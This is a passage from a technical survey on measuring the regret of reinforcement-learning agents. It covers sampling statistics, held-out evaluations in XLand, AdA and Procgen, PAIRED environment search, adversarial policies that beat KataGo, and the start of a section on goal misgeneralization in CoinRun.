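The floor of one half also limits how much sampling error can affect regret. An error of 5 percentage points in the measured success rate changes regret by at most 0.1, but it could change regret by as much as 1 if the best policy succeeded only 5% of the time. A tester would need about 55 times as many runs to measure a regret of 0.1 on such a goal as precisely as on the stopped machine.

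Richens and colleagues' experiment used goals without this floor, each offering a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. Suppose a bolt loosens 60% of the time but the robot acts as if the figure were 50%. Given a choice between 50 successes in a row and 40 failures in a row, it chooses the failures. Its chance of success is then about 1/67,000 of the best available, so its regret is nearly 1. On threshold goals with 50 attempts, the same mistaken figure produces a regret of at most 0.89. This probably helps explain why the agents in the experiment had such high worst-case regret, and it means that regret values from different kinds of goal aren't comparable.

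### What a regret of 0.1 permits

A regret of 0.1 on a threshold goal doesn't mean that the agent chooses correctly 90% of the time. Nayebi gives the exact relation. Let the margin m be the distance between either branch's chance of success and one half, and let w be the probability that the agent picks the worse branch. The better branch succeeds with probability ½ + m and the worse with probability ½ − m, so the agent's success rate is

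(1 − w)(½ + m) + w(½ − m) = ½ + m − 2mw.

The shortfall is 2mw. Dividing it by the optimum, ½ + m, gives

δ = w · 4m/(1 + 2m).

When the branches have chances of 75% and 25%, the margin is 0.25, and an agent with a regret of 0.1 picks the worse branch 15% of the time. When the chances are 55% and 45%, the margin is 0.05, and the same regret allows a wrong choice 55% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. If the margin is below about 0.026, the agent can choose wrongly every time and still keep its regret within 0.1. With a margin of 0.25, a deterministic agent's regret is either 0 or about 0.67, so it must choose correctly to stay within that limit.

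A test of close calls is therefore very easy to pass. If every goal has a margin of 0.05, an agent that picks its button at random has a regret of only 0.09. A tester can require a minimum share of confident bets, as Nayebi does, and can also compute the regret of two simple policies on the same goals, one that picks at random and one that always presses the same button. If either policy's regret is close to the agent's, the goals are too easy to establish competence.

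The formula covers only mistakes in the first choice. Suppose the robot also loses count and abandons the task in 5% of its runs, whichever button it pressed. A regret of 0.1 from wrong choices then becomes 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.145. A tester who records only which button the robot presses will miss the difference, so at least some runs should continue to the end.

### The number of runs

The usual textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval gives the number of runs needed to measure the robot's 72% success rate to within 5 points:

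1.96² × 0.72 × 0.28 / 0.05² ≈ 310.

Testing 300 goals of similar difficulty takes about 93,000 runs. A fast simulator can do that easily, but a physical robot completing ten runs an hour would need more than a year running nonstop. The result is also fairly coarse, because a five-point error in the success rate corresponds to an error of 0.0625 in regret. The tester would know only that regret on a goal lies between about 0.04 and 0.16. Measuring it to within 0.01 would take about 12,100 runs per goal, or 3.6 million in total.

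Budde and colleagues warn against the textbook formula because, for some success rates, its intervals miss the true value more often than they should. A bound that Masashi Okamoto proved in 1959 avoids this problem at every success rate, but it requires 738 runs for the same precision. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution and needs about 400 runs in the worst case.

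They also show that checking the interval after every run and stopping as soon as it looks narrow enough is unsafe. The estimated success rate and the width of the interval depend on the same runs, so an unrepresentative series can end the experiment early. Of the ten simulation tools they surveyed that let users specify the precision of a probability estimate, only two used a method with a proven guarantee. A sound alternative is to set aside part of the permitted error for a rough first estimate, then use that estimate to fix the number of runs in the second stage.

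If a tester checks 300 goals with separate 95% intervals, about 15 of the intervals could be wrong. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the tester can divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the goals. Okamoto's bound then requires about 1,880 runs per goal, or 564,000 altogether.

A tester who only needs to know whether the agent meets a limit can run fewer trials, because there is no need to measure the exact success rate. With an optimum of 80% and a limit of δ = 0.2, the robot passes if its success rate is at least 64%. A sequential probability ratio test is designed for such yes-or-no questions and can stop early without losing its guarantee. The tester has to specify beforehand a narrow band around 64% within which either answer is acceptable.

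The other shortcut estimates average regret from one run on each of many randomly drawn goals, as long as the tester knows each goal's optimum V*. A failed run counts as 1 and a successful run as 1 − 1/V*, and the mean of these values is an unbiased estimate. For threshold goals the values lie between −1 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, a general form of Okamoto's bound, about 2,950 runs are enough for a precision of 0.05. This is far fewer than 93,000 runs, but it doesn't estimate regret for any individual goal.

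### The number of goals

Suppose a tester draws 300 goals at random, measures the agent's regret on each one accurately, and finds that it never exceeds the limit. If regret exceeded the limit on a share x of all the goals in the set, the chance of missing every such goal would be (1 − x)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when x is about 0.01, so the tester can be 95% confident that regret exceeds the limit on at most about 1% of the goals.

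In an environment with 100,000 diagnostic goals, that allows up to 1,000 violations, and the agent's regret could be 1 on each. Reducing the possible share to 0.01% would require testing about 30,000 goals without finding a violation. Sampling can't limit the regret on the worst goal unless it covers every goal, so a tester concerned with worst-case regret also has to search deliberately for failures (a later section covers such searches).

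Random sampling is much less useful for the full set of goals in the original theorem, because that set grows doubly exponentially, as Cifuentes calculated. Even for a single bolt, fifty attempts can produce 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, different patterns of success and failure. A goal may accept any collection of these patterns, so there are 2 to the power of 2⁵⁰ possible goals, a number with about 340 trillion digits. One per cent of that number still has about 340 trillion digits.

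Most of these goals are also useless as tests. Suppose the tester chooses the patterns for the green button and the red button separately at random. Each collection will contain about half of all the patterns, and its total probability will almost always be very close to one half. The two buttons then have nearly the same chance of success, so even a robot that chooses between them at random has almost no regret. The tester could draw 300 such goals, find no violation, and learn nothing about competence. A result about "99% of goals" therefore means little without a description of how the tester drew them. Drawing from the diagnostic goals, perhaps with a fixed share at each margin, is more informative.

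### Distributions and worst values

An average can hide large differences in how agents fail. When Rutherford and colleagues compared training methods on their navigation task, the agents had similar success rates over all levels but quite different rates on their worst levels. To find those levels, the researchers ran each agent ten times on each of 10,000 random solvable levels. They then reran each agent on the levels where it did worst and reported the average from these new runs.

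The second set matters because the worst results are partly bad luck. If an agent had a true success rate of 80% on every one of the 10,000 levels, then after ten runs on each, the worst 1% of levels would show an average success rate of about 43%. New runs on the same levels would average about 80%. When some levels really are harder, the new average can still be too high. Ten runs won't identify all of the hardest levels, so the selected group will contain some easier ones and its average will be a little better than that of the true worst 1%.

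A sample of goals can also be used to estimate the whole distribution of an agent's regret across goals. For bounded quantities such as regret, Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error at every point of the distribution at once. With 300 goals, the limit is about 8 percentage points at 95% confidence, so if 90% of the sampled goals have a regret below 0.1, then between 82% and 98% of the whole set do. This assumes that regret is measured accurately on each sampled goal. Too few runs per goal would add further error.

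Rutherford and colleagues also average their results over several networks trained from different random starting points. Averaging suits comparisons of training methods, but a competence premise concerns one agent. If two networks out of ten fail the premise, the tester should identify them, because they will need to be treated separately in the later search for a world model.

### Reporting checklist

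A report of measured regret should include:

- the goals, their depth, the starting states, any time limit, and the rule for drawing a sample;
- the definition of regret, and what happened to goals that no policy can achieve;
- the reference for each optimum and the likely direction of its error, with both bounds on regret where two references are available;
- the number of runs per goal, the type of confidence interval, and whether the tester fixed the number of runs in advance;
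- the exact network, and whether it sampled its actions or always took the most probable one;
- the distribution of regret and its average, and the largest value with a second measurement from new runs;
- the margins of any threshold goals, and the regret of coin-tossing and constant policies on the same goals;
- the share of untested goals that could still exceed the limit.

Negative regret on a single goal may be due to chance, but if it is common or larger than the sampling error, the reference is below the true optimum. The reference is probably also too low if the specialist's success rate was still rising when training stopped, or if the planner's answer changes when it runs for longer.

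If a cluster of goals has a regret of exactly 1, the agent may have a real weakness, but it is also possible that the goals are impossible, that the agent received them in a format it could not read, or that the scoring program has a bug. Watching a few complete runs will often show which explanation is right. If regret calculated from the agent's first choices is clearly lower than regret from complete runs, either the agent is failing to carry out the branches it chooses or the tester has the wrong transition probabilities.

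## Held-out tests of agents trained on procedurally generated worlds

Some developers have trained reinforcement-learning agents on millions or billions of computer-generated tasks, then tested them on held-out tasks. These tests are an obvious place to look for a trained network that meets a competence premise. The developers had other aims, mostly to compare training methods, but the published figures are often enough to bound an agent's regret.

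### Levels built from a random seed

In procedural generation, a program builds each level of an environment from a random number called a seed. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) used this method for XLand, DeepMind's family of three-dimensional worlds. The program fills a grid with floor tiles and ramps that fit together, scatters objects over the floor and picks the lighting. A nine-by-nine grid allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts.

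Each new seed gives a new level from the same distribution, so a tester can treat unseen levels as a random sample. As with sampled goals, if the tester found no violations in 1,000 levels, they could be 95% confident that violations occur in at most about 0.3% of levels from that distribution. The result doesn't extend to levels the program never generates.

How well an agent does on new levels depends partly on how many levels it trained on. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents Procgen, a set of 16 video games with generated levels. In the standard test, described in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), an agent trains on 200 levels of a game in easy mode or 500 in hard mode, then plays test levels drawn from the full distribution. Agents trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, do significantly worse on the test levels than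 on the training levels in all 16 games.

An agent trained on only 200 levels could do well on them by memorising a list of actions for each. Procgen has 15 actions, so a list of 500 actions takes up about 2,000 bits, and lists for 200 levels take up about 390,000 bits. A network with a million 16-bit parameters could store 40 times that much. Without compression, it could hold lists for about 8,000 levels. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) describes a drone-racing case that resembles this kind of learning, in which an agent turned right on an unseen track and crashed because the first turn in training had been to the right.

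A standard statistical bound relates the size of the gap to the number of training levels. Suppose the N training levels are a random sample and the policy can be written in b bits, with b fixed in advance. Then, with 95% confidence, the agent's average success rate on new levels is lower than on its training levels by at most

√( (b ln 2 + ln 20) / (2N) ).

For a policy that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is above 1 with 200 training levels, so it doesn't rule out perfect success in training and total failure everywhere else. It falls to 0.83 with 500 levels and to 0.06 with 100,000. Real networks take far more than 1,000 bits to describe, so the tester has to measure the gap between training and held-out performance. A small gap isn't evidence of competence, since an agent that acts at random does equally badly on both sets of levels.

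### XLand: one attempt at each task

A task in XLand combines a world, a game and one or two other players. The game gives each player a goal, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent receives its goal and an image from its own viewpoint, and it earns one point for each time step the goal is satisfied. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

To keep the test tasks separate, Stooke and colleagues discarded any training world or game that matched one in the test set, including games that differed only in the colours of the objects. The test set contained 1,678 world-game pairs, each played with seven different sets of co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. The researchers chose the games to give equal weight to different degrees of competition and numbers of conditions, so percentages of test tasks reflect that weighting. The agent played one episode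 of each task, with no further training.

The researchers used the best mixture of previously trained agents as a substitute for the optimum. They divided the agent's score by this reference and reported percentiles from 0 to 50, so that high scores on easy tasks could not hide failures on others. The final agent scored above zero on 95% of the test tasks, and its score relative to the reference was 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median. If we treat the reference as the true optimum and count any score above 100% as zero regret, the average regret was between about 0.06 and 0.17.

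The agent's median normalised score of 112% means that it beat the reference by at least 12% on half of the tasks, so the reference was below the optimum on those tasks. If the best possible score on a typical task were 1.5 times the reference, the median regret would be about 0.25. The agent's normalised scores were highest on the more competitive games and those with many conditions. Stooke and colleagues describe these as the largest improvements over the earlier agents, but they may also be the tasks where the reference is furthest below the optimum, and so least useful for estimating regret.

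The agent scored zero on about 5% of the test tasks. Nearly all of these required it to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one task a physics bug had put the target out of reach. The researchers concluded that even a human could not solve these tasks and excluded them. The agent scored on every remaining task. Excluding tasks this way is risky because a tester may mistake a hard task for an impossible one.

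The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, many of them unlike anything the generator would produce. The agent scored zero on six.

| Hand-written task | What the agent had to do |
|---|---|
| Find Cube With Teaser | Reach a cube that it could see but not walk straight to |
| Make Follow Easy | Lead a player that follows it onto a particular floor |
| Make Follow Hard | Do the same with a higher and smaller floor |
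| Sheep Herder | Make another player stand near a set of objects |
| Tool Use Climb 1 | Use objects to climb to a higher floor |
| Tool Use Gap 2 | Reach an object across a wide gap |

Make Follow Easy closely resembles the test tasks that the researchers set aside as impossible, except that the other player cooperates. After about 30 minutes of extra training on it, the agent scored consistently, so the task was solvable and the original agent's regret on it was 1. No worst-case premise with δ below 1 can hold for the original agent if the goal set includes this task. The climbing task is a warning against relying on anecdotes, because the paper also describes an episode in which the agent reached a higher floor by throwing a slab against it and freezing the slab in place.

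On the hand-written tasks, the agent's average return was 585 points. No policy can earn more than 900, so the agent's average regret was at most 0.35. If all six tasks it failed were solvable, its average regret was at least 6/42, or 0.14. The upper limit also applies to regret as the theorems define it, in terms of the probability of success. A run that never satisfies the goal earns nothing and a successful run earns at most 900, so an average return of 585 requires a success rate of at least 65%.

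The scores after extra training provide a second reference. On a selection of the hand-written tasks, the original agent earned 39% of the 900-point maximum, and copies with extra training on each task earned 77%. Over these tasks together, the original agent's regret was therefore between 0.49 and 0.61. These tasks may have been unusually hard, but the contrast with a median score of 112% shows how much the measured performance depends on the reference. Some of this regret could also come from slowness. If the best policy reaches its goal at step 90 and the agent always reaches it at step 450, the agent's regret is 0.44 when measured in points but zero when measured in probability of success.

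### AdA: up to thirteen attempts

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, presents AdA, an agent trained to work out the rules of an unfamiliar world by experiment. The paper's version of XLand adds production rules. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come near each other. A task can hide some or all of its rules, so the agent has to discover them.

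AdA can attempt the same task several times. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between trials, but the agent's memory does not. AdA trained with one to six trials per task. In testing it had up to 13, and only the last one counted towards its score. More trials improved its score on over 80% of the test tasks.

The Adaptive Agents Team tested AdA on 1,000 tasks from the training distribution and checked that none of them appeared in training. It also used 58 hand-written tasks, 30 for a single agent and 28 for several. The team then trained AdA further on the test tasks to get a reference score that approximates what it would achieve with unlimited trials. Like any trained specialist's score, this reference can understate regret. Dividing by it would also be impossible on any task where the specialist scored zero.

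The paper plots the distribution of scores over the test tasks and compares versions of the agent by their median and 20th percentile scores. The 20th percentile is more informative about failure than an average, but it does not measure how low the scores in the bottom fifth are. If an agent's 20th percentile were 80% of the true optimum, its average regret could be as high as 0.36 and its worst-case regret could be 1.

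The hand-written tasks again exposed failures that the generated ones could easily miss. People solved a few that AdA could not, including Spacer Tool, in which the agent must use one object to move another. The team says this situation is extremely rare in XLand. If it came up in one generated task in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a one in ten chance of including it. AdA solved other tasks that the human players did not, probably because those tasks needed precise control. The players also reported lag, so their scores are a poor estimate of the optimum.

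The number of training tasks still mattered at this scale. The team compared a pool of 200 million tasks, which combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, with a pool of 25 billion, which combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Networks of the same size did better on the test tasks after training on the larger pool, especially at the 20th percentile, and the difference was greater for the larger network. The team takes this to mean that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a small pool, and the pool of 200 million tasks was small in the sense that it contained only 4,000 different worlds.

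### Evaluations since 2024

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that carries out instructions in virtual worlds. Its developers held out whole environments instead of levels, which is a harder test of generalisation. SIMA 2 outperformed its predecessor, SIMA 1, in both held-out environments with automatic scoring, the game ASKA and the Minecraft-based MineDojo. This comparison shows progress but doesn't bound regret. A success rate would, because regret can't exceed the failure rate. Two environments are also too few to support a claim about games in general, particularly since they weren't chosen at random.

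The developers also tried SIMA 2 in worlds from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive environments, but assessed those runs only qualitatively. Such worlds could supply an endless variety of held-out tasks. However, regret would be hard to measure in them, because their transition probabilities are implicit in the generating network and a planning program would have no explicit rules to use.

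The drone-racing research has a better reference, which is a set of specialists trained on individual tracks. Its generalist agent flew 14.52% slower than these specialists on unseen tracks, some generated and others designed by people. The shortfall is small, but it can't be converted directly into regret. If a specialist needs 10 seconds for a lap and the generalist needs about 11.5, both have zero regret on the goal of finishing eventually, but the generalist has a regret of 1 on the goal of finishing within 11 seconds.

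*Kinetix* (2024) uses open-ended, physics-based control tasks. Positions and speeds in these tasks vary continuously, so the theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't apply unless a tester rounds them to a finite set of values and checks that the rounded states still have fixed transition probabilities.

### Goals without counts or sequences

Even very low regret on the XLand tests would not satisfy the theorems' premises, because the goals are the wrong kind. XLand does have either-or goals, with up to three options each. In one episode, the agent was carrying a black pyramid towards an orange floor, saw a yellow sphere and took the pyramid there instead, which also satisfied its goal. Its choice gives some evidence about which option it expected to be quicker or easier.

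The diagnostic goals in the proofs depend on how many attempts succeed. An XLand goal depends only on the current state of the world, so it cannot refer to that number unless something in the world records it. Most of XLand's difficulty also comes from navigation, hidden objects and other players, and few of its actions have chance outcomes, like a bolt that loosens 60% of the time.

Testing every transition would also be infeasible. XLand's controls combine into 2,100 possible actions. Even if a tester described the state only by which of 81 tiles the agent was standing on, testing each transition at 50 thresholds would require nearly 690 million diagnostic goals.

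### Hidden states and deadlines

An XLand agent sees only what is in front of it and doesn't know the other players' goals, so the original theorem doesn't apply. Cifuentes's extension to hidden states assumes there is no deadline, but XLand episodes end after two minutes and AdA's trials end after at most 40 seconds.

Nayebi's theorems about memory are a closer fit because they concern bets on future observations. One pair of XLand tasks comes close to the kind of test they require. The agent sees a yellow cube on the left and a black cube on the right, and must choose a path that takes both out of view. It scored above zero whichever cube was the target. But as described, the cubes stay on the same sides in both tasks, so an agent could in principle succeed by associating each colour with a direction. A tester would have to swap the cubes at random before concluding anything about memory.

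Many tasks also violate the condition that every state is reachable from every other. XLand's agents trained in worlds with no inescapable regions. When a hand-written task put a chasm in the way, the agent fell in and stayed there. In one of AdA's tasks, combining the wrong pair of objects makes them disappear for the rest of the trial.

### Agents that are still learning

The theorems compare an agent with the best policy for an environment with fixed transition probabilities. AdA's network weights are fixed during testing, so its behaviour is still formally a policy that depends on everything in its memory. However, AdA starts each task without knowing some of the rules, so "the best policy" is ambiguous.

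Suppose an agent must choose between two pairs of objects that look equally promising, where combining one pair produces the target and combining the other makes both objects vanish. A policy that knows the rule succeeds every time. The best policy that doesn't know it succeeds half the time on the first trial and every time on the second, since either result reveals the answer. That policy's first-trial regret is 0.5 against the informed policy, but zero against the best uninformed one. AdA's reference agent had already trained on the test tasks and could have learned their rules, so a low first-trial score may reflect ignorance that no agent new to the tasks could have avoided.

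The predicted structure changes as the agent's policy changes. Before the first trial, we could expect to recover at most a model of which rules are common. After several trials, the model should include the rule of this particular world. A premise test has to specify which of these models it is meant to detect and measure regret at the same point in the agent's experience.

### What a premise test would have to add

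Testers could limit regret more tightly on existing tasks by calculating a better upper bound on the return for each one. If no policy could reach a task's target before step 90, the maximum return would be 810 rather than 900, and a return of 585 would imply a regret of at most 0.28 instead of 0.35. For each task with a score of zero, the report should either explain why the task is impossible or give evidence that some policy has solved it. It should also state how often the agent ever satisfies the goal, since a low score can result from either failure or delay.

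*Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) points out that reliable conclusions require many new environments. It proposes "certificates of correct generalization", conditions on behaviour that a well-generalising agent should satisfy across tasks. Checking these might reveal failures with fewer runs, but a tester would need a proof that satisfying a certificate limits regret before using it in a premise test.

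The larger addition is a set of diagnostic goals. A production rule could be made random, so that bringing two objects together produces a pyramid with probability p, after which the objects return to their places. The agent would first step on a green tile to bet on few pyramids or a red tile to bet on many. It would then carry out the attempts while the environment kept a visible count. The agent would have to train on goals of this type, because otherwise it might fail only from misreading them. Some probabilities and thresholds would be held out for the test.

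To stay close to the theorems, a test should keep everything relevant in view and allow enough time that the deadline never determines the outcome. The time requirement limits how precise the prediction can be. If each attempt takes five seconds, a two-minute episode has room for 24. With 24 attempts, p = 0.5 and a regret of 0.1, Cifuentes's bound allows an error of about 0.19 for an agent that samples its actions, so most testers would want longer episodes.

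For an agent like AdA, the tester also saves the agent's memory after a fixed number of trials and starts every diagnostic goal from a copy, so that pursuing one goal doesn't affect its behavior on the next. The agent must be able to handle a new goal partway through an episode. Stooke and colleagues found that their XLand agent could do so on 500 simple tasks, scoring almost the same as when they reset its memory at the switch. The tester should then compare the recovered probability with what the agent has observed as well as with the true value. After ten attempts at a rule that works half the time, the observed success rate has a standard error of 0.16, and even an ideal learner's estimate would often be off by that much.

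## Searching for the failures that averages hide

Random held-out tasks will usually miss a rare failure, so anyone testing a worst-case premise also has to search for bad cases deliberately. This matters most when the premise covers changes to the environment, because even a small environment can change in infinitely many ways.

### A premise about changed environments

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a forerunner of the theorem of Richens and colleagues. The earlier theorem fixes the agent's goal and varies the environment, whereas the later one does the reverse.

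The predicted structure is a causal model. It consists of a graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Suppose machines with loose bolts are often hot. Heat might loosen the bolts, or loose bolts might cause friction and heat, and records of past machines may fit both explanations equally well. A tester can find out which is right by intervening, which means changing a variable from outside. If cooling the machines with a fan doesn't change the number of loose bolts, the heat wasn't loosening them.

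The premise covers local interventions, which change a variable's value by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. The rule might set every machine to "cool" or raise every temperature by ten degrees. The premise also covers mixtures, in which the tester applies one intervention with probability q and another otherwise. The agent knows which intervention or mixture the tester chose, but gets no practice in the changed environment.

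If the agent is optimal under every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the causal model of all the variables that affect its success, including those it never observes. If the agent has a small amount of regret, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it. The recovered graph may then lack some weak links, but it contains no false ones. Richens and Everitt define regret as a difference in expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than as a share of the best achievable expected utility.

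The theorem mainly requires that the best decision depend on the state of the environment and that the agent's decision not alter the variables that determine its success. The result also holds only for "almost all" environments, because a variable can affect success without affecting which decision is best. If a draught makes repair times more erratic but leaves the average unchanged, the best decision stays the same for a robot judged only on the average, so its policy contains no information about the draught.

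### Recovering causes from the points where a policy switches

The proof finds the mixture at which the agent's best decision changes. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives a worked example whose numbers can be applied to the maintenance robot. Suppose the robot can carry only one tool to a stopped machine and has to choose it before seeing the machine. The fault is a broken belt 70% of the time in a cool machine and 10% of the time in a hot one, and otherwise it is a loose bolt. The tester doesn't know these figures and can see only which tool the robot takes.

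The tester announces a mixture. With probability q, the tester will cool the machine and leave the fault to chance, and otherwise will loosen a bolt by hand. The chance of a broken belt is then 0.7q, so as q rises, an optimal robot switches from the spanner to the belt kit when 0.7q passes one half, at q = 5/7. The tester recovers the 0.7 by dividing one half by 5/7.

For hot machines, the tester heats the machine with probability q and otherwise breaks the belt. The chance of a loose bolt is 0.9q, so the switch comes at q = 5/9. From this, the tester recovers the 90% chance of a loose bolt when the machine is heated. Forcing the temperature up or down changed the probability of each fault, so temperature must affect which fault occurs. If loose bolts had caused the heat instead, both calculations would have given the same chance of a broken belt.

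Suppose the robot may have a regret of up to 0.1. In the first mixture, the two tools' chances of success differ by |1.4q − 1|, so the robot may take either tool when q is between about 0.64 and 0.79. The tester's estimate of the chance that a cool machine has a broken belt could then be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.78, and the estimate for a hot machine anywhere from 0 to 0.18. These ranges don't overlap, so the tester can still conclude that temperature matters. If heat had lowered the chance of a broken belt only from 0.70 to 0.65, the ranges would have overlapped and the recovered graph would have omitted the link.

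Richens and Everitt tested this procedure on 1,000 environments, each with two hidden binary variables, two possible actions, and randomly chosen probabilities, utilities and direction of causation. With regret of up to 30% of the original difference in expected utility between the two actions, the procedure still found the correct graph in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents were simulations that picked at random whenever the worse action was within the regret limit. The experiment shows that the procedure can work even when agents have substantial regret, but it provides no evidence about whether trained networks meet the premise.

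Most robots alter the things that determine their success. Ceriscioli and Mohan extend the theorem to such agents in the workshop paper *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025). One of their examples is a sprinkler controller that gains utility from wet grass but loses some by using water. Their algorithm requires an optimal policy, a known utility function, and advance knowledge of how the agent's action affects the variables it acts on directly. For the sprinkler, the tester would need to know how rain and watering wet the grass, and the algorithm would then recover how the chance of rain depends on the month. Needing this advance knowledge seriously limits the algorithm's use for learning what an agent knows about the effects of its own actions.

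The premise is also hard to check. If the tester can leave each of ten yes-or-no variables alone, reverse it, or fix it at either value, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations of local interventions, before counting mixtures of them. The tester can try them all in a small simulation, but in anything larger has to search for the interventions that cause the most regret.

### Estimating regret from the gap between two agents

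*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, a training method that searches for such environments automatically. A generator network designs environments. The agent in training, called the protagonist, attempts them, and so does a second agent, called the antagonist. The generator's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, which is an estimate of the protagonist's regret.

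A generator rewarded only for making the protagonist fail could build a maze with no exit. Under PAIRED, such a maze earns the generator no reward, because the antagonist fails too. Agents trained with PAIRED did better in unfamiliar environments than agents trained on random environments or against a generator rewarded only for making them fail.

The same search can test a finished agent if the tester freezes the protagonist and trains only the antagonist and the generator. Like any trained specialist, the antagonist may be far from optimal, which makes the estimated regret too small. Suppose the best policy would solve a maze 90% of the time, the protagonist solves it 10% of the time, and the antagonist 15%. The true difference is 80 percentage points but the estimate is only 5, so the generator moves on to other mazes, even though this is the kind of failure the tester most wants to find.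 This problem is likely when both agents have the same architecture and learn from the same environments, since they may have the same weaknesses.

Scoring the antagonist by its best run causes the opposite error. If two optimal agents each solve a maze half the time, at least one of the antagonist's ten attempts will almost certainly succeed, so the protagonist will appear to fall short by 0.5.

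PAIRED is guaranteed to generate the environments with the highest regret only at a Nash equilibrium, where neither the protagonist nor the generator and antagonist together could do better by changing strategy. Training may never reach one. Later methods often drop the antagonist and estimate regret from the agent's own predictions, but Rutherford and colleagues found these estimates unreliable.

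A large gap between the antagonist's and the agent's success rates is more informative than a small one. If new runs confirm that the antagonist succeeds 60% of the time where the agent succeeds 10% of the time, the agent's regret is at least 1 − 0.10/0.60, or 0.83, however good the best policy is. A gap near zero could mean that the agent is excellent, that the environment is impossible, or that both agents are bad at it.

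### Adversaries that beat KataGo

Opponents trained to beat one particular agent have exposed much larger failures. The best-documented case is KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go far better than any human. The theorems don't cover Go, partly because its rules usually forbid returning to an earlier board position, but the case shows that a deliberate search can find large failures in an agent with excellent average performance.

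KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to examine possible continuations. KataGo's strength depends on how many positions the search examines per move, called visits. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against frozen copies of KataGo. Each adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It first played early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

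The successful adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, already a superhuman setting. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

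The adversary is bad at Go and loses to amateurs, so a policy that beats it exists. Even if the best policy won only 90% of games against it, KataGo's 2.7% win rate would amount to a regret of 0.97. A Go expert on the research team learned the adversary's strategy from game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, so the weakness doesn't depend on one exact sequence of moves.

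People had played and analysed games with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. The search that found it used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training.

### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. It lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023 that used only 32 visits. But after further training against the defended networks, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

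*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on later KataGo networks and tests of two other defences. The first was nine rounds of training in which the adversary and KataGo took turns adapting to each other. The second was a new Go program built on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. If convolution had caused the weakness, the new program should not have had it.

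| Defending program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, practice on ring positions | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
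| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, practice on the newer attacks too | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds against adversaries | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

In the gift attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to recapture one, but the rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. The attack doesn't involve rings, so training on ring positions gave no protection against it.

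More search helps the defender. The research institute FAR.AI reports in *Beyond the Board* that the December 2023 ring attack won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. However, a different adversary won 56% of games at 65,536 visits against the May 2024 network, which had trained on more attacks. A win rate depends on the quality of the attack as well as the defence, so a low one may mean only that the search for an attack was poor.

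For example, Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary from an early checkpoint against the program that had gone through nine rounds. The new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and its progress stalled. Someone who had run only that search might have concluded that the program was fairly safe at high visit counts, but the adversary from the ninth round beat it in 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

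As of June 2024, none of the defences Tseng and colleagues tested had withstood newly trained adversaries. Attacks had become harder, especially at high visit counts, and the researchers thought that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The newest KataGo network in their tests was from May 2024, so the results don't establish how vulnerable later versions are.

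### Failing at a goal or pursuing a different one

An agent with high regret didn't achieve the goal, but it could have failed in different ways. The clearest examples come from CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent starts at the left of a generated level and has to reach a coin without touching monsters or lava. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, against a wall, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

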